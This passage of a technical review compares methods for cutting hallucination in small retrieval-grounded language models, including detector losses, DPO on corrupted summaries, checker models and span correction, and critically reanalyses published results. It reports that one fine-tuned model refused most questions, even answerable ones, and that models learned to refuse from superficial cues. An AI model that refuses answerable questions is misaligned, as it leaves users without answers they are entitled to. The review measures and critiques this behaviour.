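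|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | SciFact | 86.4 | 36.0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SciFact | 86.8 | 43.2 | 100 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B | SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 | 100 | 20.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | HealthVer | 65.1 | 59.2 | 71.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HealthVer | 53.6 | 37.9 | 64.5 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HealthVer | 65.2 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 74.3 |

The models trained on SciFact did much better on its test set than elsewhere. Mistral trained on HealthVer, however, scored higher on SciFact than on HealthVer. Kumar describes this as robust transfer, which is fair for Mistral and roughly fair for Phi-3. Qwen did poorly on both datasets, so good training data alone did not guarantee robust transfer.

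Recognising contradictions transferred less well than the other judgements. The HealthVer-trained Mistral scored 77.8 on SciFact's supported claims but 55.7 on its refuted ones. Even a specialised biomedical model trained on ten times as many HealthVer examples scored only 29.1 on the refuted claims. A company that needs a model to detect when a customer's statement contradicts a policy should test for that separately.

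The shortcut also changes the comparison with larger models. Kumar reports that Mistral trained on SciFact scored 88.4 and GPT-4o 85.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the label that Mistral could infer from an empty field, the averages are about 82.6 for Mistral and 87.3 for GPT-4o. HealthVer has no such shortcut, and there the Mistral trained on that dataset scored 65.2 and GPT-4o 53.2, which is better evidence that fine-tuning helps.

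Kumar's example of successful training has the same weakness. Given no evidence for or against the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, GPT-4o called the claim refuted, presumably from prior knowledge of the drugs. Mistral answered that there was too little information. Kumar takes this to mean that training made Mistral prioritize evidence over prior knowledge, but a model that only checks whether the evidence field is empty would give the same answer.

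Developers who write their own refusal examples can accidentally teach the model shortcuts. If every refusal in the training data follows two passages and every answer follows four, the model can learn to refuse based on the number of passages. Before training, a developer can check for this by fitting a simple classifier to predict which targets are refusals from features such as the number of passages, their length and their source. If the classifier does better than chance, the examples need rebalancing. The developer still needs to test the model on documents and questions of a different origin, because the classifier can only detect shortcuts that use the features it was given.

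## Training signals and checkers added to supervised fine-tuning

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss gives a wrong number no more weight than a misplaced comma. The training data also contains no examples of bad answers. If the correct token is "five", training raises its probability and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, but it doesn't specifically mark "three" as an error.

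Factual errors take up very little of an answer. *BALTO* (2026) reports that unsupported tokens made up 2.77% of Qwen3 8B's average answer to questions about financial data. Some researchers have therefore added training signals that single out particular words or contrast good answers with bad ones. Others use a second model to check the finished answer.

### A detector trained inside the model

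Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small detector to a middle layer of the language model. For each token of an answer, the detector reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the token is unsupported. Training minimises

L = L_text + λ × L_detect

where L_text is the ordinary SFT loss, L_detect measures how far the detector's estimates are from the correct labels, and λ is 1. Both terms update the same LoRA weights, so the model develops internal states that separate supported tokens from unsupported ones more clearly. L_detect does not directly penalise the model for writing an unsupported token. Any fall in hallucination is a side effect of the change in internal states.

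To create the labels, Ridder and colleagues took Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, so that the models could not have learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. Each question appeared once with the passage that answers it and once with only similar passages. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters responded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words in their responses.

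As a control, Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on reference answers using ordinary LoRA, with no detector. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

| Model and training | Hallucinated, all questions | Hallucinated, answerable | Hallucinated, unanswerable | Unanswerable questions refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 56.98% | 43.02% | 70.94% | 36% | 10% |
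| Llama 2 7B, text only | 43.83% | 60.89% | 26.78% | 75% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B, text and detector | 13.29% | 15.53% | 11.06% | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B, none | 5.57% | 8.25% | 2.89% | 87% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B, text and detector | 3.59% | 5.50% | 1.69% | 92% | 1% |

Text-only training, the control, helped with unanswerable questions but made the model refuse 66.63% of all questions, although half of them had an answer. It also seems to have increased hallucination on answerable questions, but much of that increase must come from refusals that were counted as hallucinations. The model answered only 42% of the answerable questions, yet 61% of its responses to them counted as hallucinated, so at least 19 points of the 61 must be refusals. They presumably counted because a claim that the passages lack the answer contradicts passages that contain it. The share of answerable questions that got a fabricated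 answer could be anywhere from 2% to 42%, compared with 33% to 43% before training, so the control is better evidence of over-refusal than of increased fabrication.

The comparison may also not isolate the detector's effect. The detector needs unsupported tokens in its training data, and in the published formula both loss terms cover the same responses. The joint version would then have been trained on the models' own labelled responses, while the control was trained on reference answers. Such heavy over-refusal is also not typical of plain SFT, since Llama 3.1 8B refused only 9% of answerable questions after Mishra and colleagues' answer-only training.

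The joint training had much less to correct in Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model, and Ridder and colleagues ran no text-only control for it. A developer starting from a recent model should expect an improvement closer to two points than to 44.

The detector remains useful after training because it scores each token as the model writes it, and it adds only 3.7 million parameters. In Qwen3 4B, a randomly chosen unsupported token received a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one 93% of the time on the researchers' own test data and 77% of the time on an unrelated benchmark. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related method, which plants errors in summaries and trains a model to predict whether each token is correct.

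### Less confidence in doubtful words

*PRISM* deals with training targets that may themselves be wrong. A preliminary step finds the words in each target that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. A sentence that depends on a riskier one inherits the higher score. Training then minimises

L = L_SFT + λ × average of [αₜ × (−log(1 − pₜ))]

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The average covers the factual tokens, and αₜ rises with the risk of the sentence.

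Suppose a target about the leave policy ends with the unsupported sentence "Any days left after that are lost." The ordinary loss raises the probability of "lost", while the added term lowers it. Before weighting, the added term is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, so it acts most strongly on confident predictions. It applies only if "lost" is the model's most likely token and would still be after the intended reduction. The method is therefore designed to reduce confidence without changing the word, and a model that always picks the most likely token could still write it. If a checker has already identified the sentence as unsupported, it is simpler to delete it from the target.

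The tests covered Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained on general chat data. The factual score averages a measure of how well the supplied text supports the answers with accuracy on two question sets that came with retrieved passages. Compared with plain SFT, the score rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama. Most of the gain for Qwen3 8B came from one of the question sets, and its support measure rose by only 0.3 points.

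The result for Qwen3 4B also depends on λ. With λ at 0.1, the setting used for the main results, the model beat plain SFT on both factual and general tests. At 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0, it did worse than plain SFT on general tests, and its factual scores ranged from 0.4 points below plain SFT's to 0.1 above. This irregular pattern could be mostly variation between training runs.

*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) softens the target for every token. Normal SFT uses hard labels, which give one token a probability of 1 and all others 0. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes models overconfident, because "physics" and "maths" are both reasonable ways to continue "The student did well in". They add a second loss term, with weight α, that pulls the small model's probabilities towards those of a larger teacher. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation has a similar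 form but no larger teacher.

The pairs were Llama 2 7B with a 13B teacher, Llama 3.1 8B with a 70B teacher, and Qwen 2.5 7B with a 32B teacher. After training on general instructions, the small models summarised news articles from two datasets. With the largest α tested for each pair, an automatic score for consistency with the article was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than after plain SFT. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. A second measure, based on the model's attention to the article, was lower in three of the six comparisons. The published results omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether either kind of training made the summaries more faithful.

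Soft labels probably help least with the words that state facts from the evidence, which matter most for reducing fabrication. Given the leave policy, for example, a good teacher model puts nearly all its probability on "five", so its soft label is almost the same as a hard label.

### Training on a clean and a corrupted summary

Preference training shows a model a bad answer alongside a good one. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) creates the bad answers by corrupting reference summaries. Software finds the names, dates and other entities in a summary, and a language model replaces them with false ones. The same language model then paraphrases at least one sentence and adds information that is not in the source. The corrupted summary should still resemble the original in style, so that the small model being trained has to learn from the factual differences.

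The training method is DPO, which Song and colleagues used for refusals. For a document x, a clean summary y⁺ and a corrupted summary y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is 0.5. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the clean summary and halves that of the corrupted one, the loss falls to 0.41. Any words the two summaries share before the first difference cancel out, so the loss depends on the altered words and what follows them. Plain SFT has no such focus. One weakness is that the loss also falls when both summaries become less probable, provided the corrupted one falls further.

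Lakara and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o split each summary into statements and judged what share of them the source supported.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the smallest model most and gave no advantage over SFT at three billion parameters or more. At 0.5B, the completeness score also rose slightly, so the gain did not come from leaving things out. But the untuned 1.5B model was more faithful than the 0.5B model after DPO, so a developer with enough memory would gain more from using the larger model. Many summaries remained faulty. In a test on 100 documents, 76 summaries from the trained 0.5B model scored below 0.9, as did 52 from the 1.5B model and 31 from the 3B model.

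The benefit depended on how Lakara and colleagues corrupted the summaries. With false entities alone, the 0.5B model scored 0.71, lower than with SFT. Adding light paraphrasing and invention raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary brought it back to 0.71. A heavily rewritten summary differs from the original in style as well as facts, and the model can learn to prefer the original for its style. Giving the model three corrupted versions of each summary instead of one did not help.

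For the leave policy, a developer could pair "up to five days" with "up to eight days", and the correct refusal on parental leave with "You get 16 weeks". The responses in each pair differ on the key fact, though the refusal and the answer also differ in style.

### A separate checker

A checker is a separate model that takes the finished answer and the evidence and classifies each claim as supported or unsupported. Adding one does not require retraining the answering model, and either model can be replaced without changing the other. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained *HalluGuard*, a checker with four billion parameters that also gives reasons for its verdict.

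Bergeron and colleagues began with 86,024 filtered web pages, which Llama 3.3 70B rewrote in 18 styles, such as reports and dialogues. The same model wrote one claim about each page. The page supported half of the claims, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter added information it did not contain. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B then each judged every claim and explained their reasoning. The researchers treated the larger model's response as the good example and the smaller model's as the bad one. They discarded pairs in which the larger model's verdict did not match the intended label, and then pairs in which two other models did not both prefer the larger model's response, which left 75,360 pairs.

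They used these pairs to train Qwen3 4B with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a term to the SFT loss that rewards the model for giving the good response higher odds than the bad one. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

On RAGTruth, the checker reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, the same as the seven-billion-parameter checker MiniCheck. However, Qwen3 4B had scored 83.7% before this training, so the training added only 0.3 percentage points. Across all 11 datasets in the benchmark, training raised the average from 73.8% to 75.7%. In the published version, Bergeron and colleagues (2026) report 84.4% on RAGTruth and 77.1% overall.

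The counts behind the 84.0% show what such a checker would do in use:

| RAGTruth label | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 984 | 282 |
| Supported | 1,396 | 13,649 |

The checker missed 22% of the unsupported claims. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 7.8% to 2.0%, but would remove more supported claims than unsupported ones. If the errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. Some of the false alarms are probably real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Checking flagged claims a second time is therefore better than deleting them automatically.

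Bergeron and colleagues also report that SFT without the preference term averaged only 48.1%, far below the untuned model. Malformed output may explain much of the drop, since random verdicts would score about 50% and any response in the wrong format counts as an error. The result therefore does not show that SFT cannot teach checking. Turning off written reasoning lowered the trained checker's score on RAGTruth by 21.8 points, but leaving it on makes users wait while the checker writes.

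Some faster checkers directly label each token as supported or unsupported. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) found that giving unsupported tokens heavy weight in the loss, to offset their rarity, made a checker for long documents flag too much. Reusing signals from inside a small language model takes even less compute. Lakara and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such signals from their 0.5B model. It caught 75% of the faulty RAGTruth summaries, but 69% of its alarms were false.

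### Correcting errors span by span

Deleting a whole answer because of one wrong date wastes the rest of it. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, trained small models to mark and correct individual errors in answers about company finances. One answer gives the interest expense on mortgage bonds due in September 2018. To make a training example, a language model changes the date and adds an invented sentence about what the company did with the money. The small model receives the faulty answer and the source, and its target repeats the answer with these markings:

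| Text in the faulty answer | Type of error | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Time | Delete and insert "September 2018" |
| The bonds mainly paid for confidential environmental projects | Unverifiable | Flag, with no replacement |

A program can then apply the edits without changing anything else, and a reviewer can see each correction. The other error types are numbers, entities, relations (such as "increased" for "decreased") and contradictions.

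Tan and colleagues trained the models on up to 36,000 examples. Two judge models scored the edited answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the source. The last column gives the F1 for finding errors in numbers.

| Editor | Score from GPT-4 Turbo | Score from o3-mini | F1 for number errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.4 | – |
| Phi-4-mini (4B), tuned | 78.4 | 69.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, tuned | 74.0 | 78.1 | 48.2 |
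| Phi-4 (14B), tuned | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| o3, not tuned | 91.0 | 94.5 | 52.2 |

Editing helped considerably, although the judges disagreed about which 4B model was better. Phi-4-mini was good at deciding whether an answer contained any error (an F1 of 88.3), but it missed 43% of the number errors, which matter most in finance, and was wrong about more than half of the spans it marked as number errors. The errors were also artificial, and Chen and colleagues found such errors much easier to detect than natural ones, so these scores probably overstate performance on real answers.

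### A checker with the wrong passage

Tests of checkers usually supply the correct evidence, but *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied it. The dataset has 646 pairs of medical answers, most of them nearly identical apart from one small factual change, such as "with" for "without". GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a checker could not identify the false one by its style. The checkers judged each answer with the correct passage, the top search result, no passage or a wrong passage. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and fabricated answers.

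| Checker | Correct passage | Search result | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 89.5 | 60.2 | 47.2 |

Both checkers did worse with a wrong passage than with none. GPT-4o's score fell from 91% to 47.2%. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 91% to 35% for one strong model, but the 35% is Qwen3 4B's score.

Kwok and colleagues conclude that the wrong passage misleads the checker. A checker that gives every answer the same verdict scores 33.3 on this test, so a simpler possibility for Qwen3 4B is that it rejected nearly every answer because the passage supported none of them. Those rejections would be correct as judgements of faithfulness to the passage. An expired leave policy would be more dangerous than an unrelated passage, because the checker would approve the old limit and reject the new one.

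Kwok and colleagues propose that the checker give no verdict when the passage shares few distinctive words with the question. In a test where half the passages were wrong, withholding a verdict on the half of cases where passage and question were least similar raised macro F1 on the rest from 61.0 to 74.2. The wrong passages were easy to recognise, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. The filter would not catch an expired leave policy, which would match the question about as well as the current policy.
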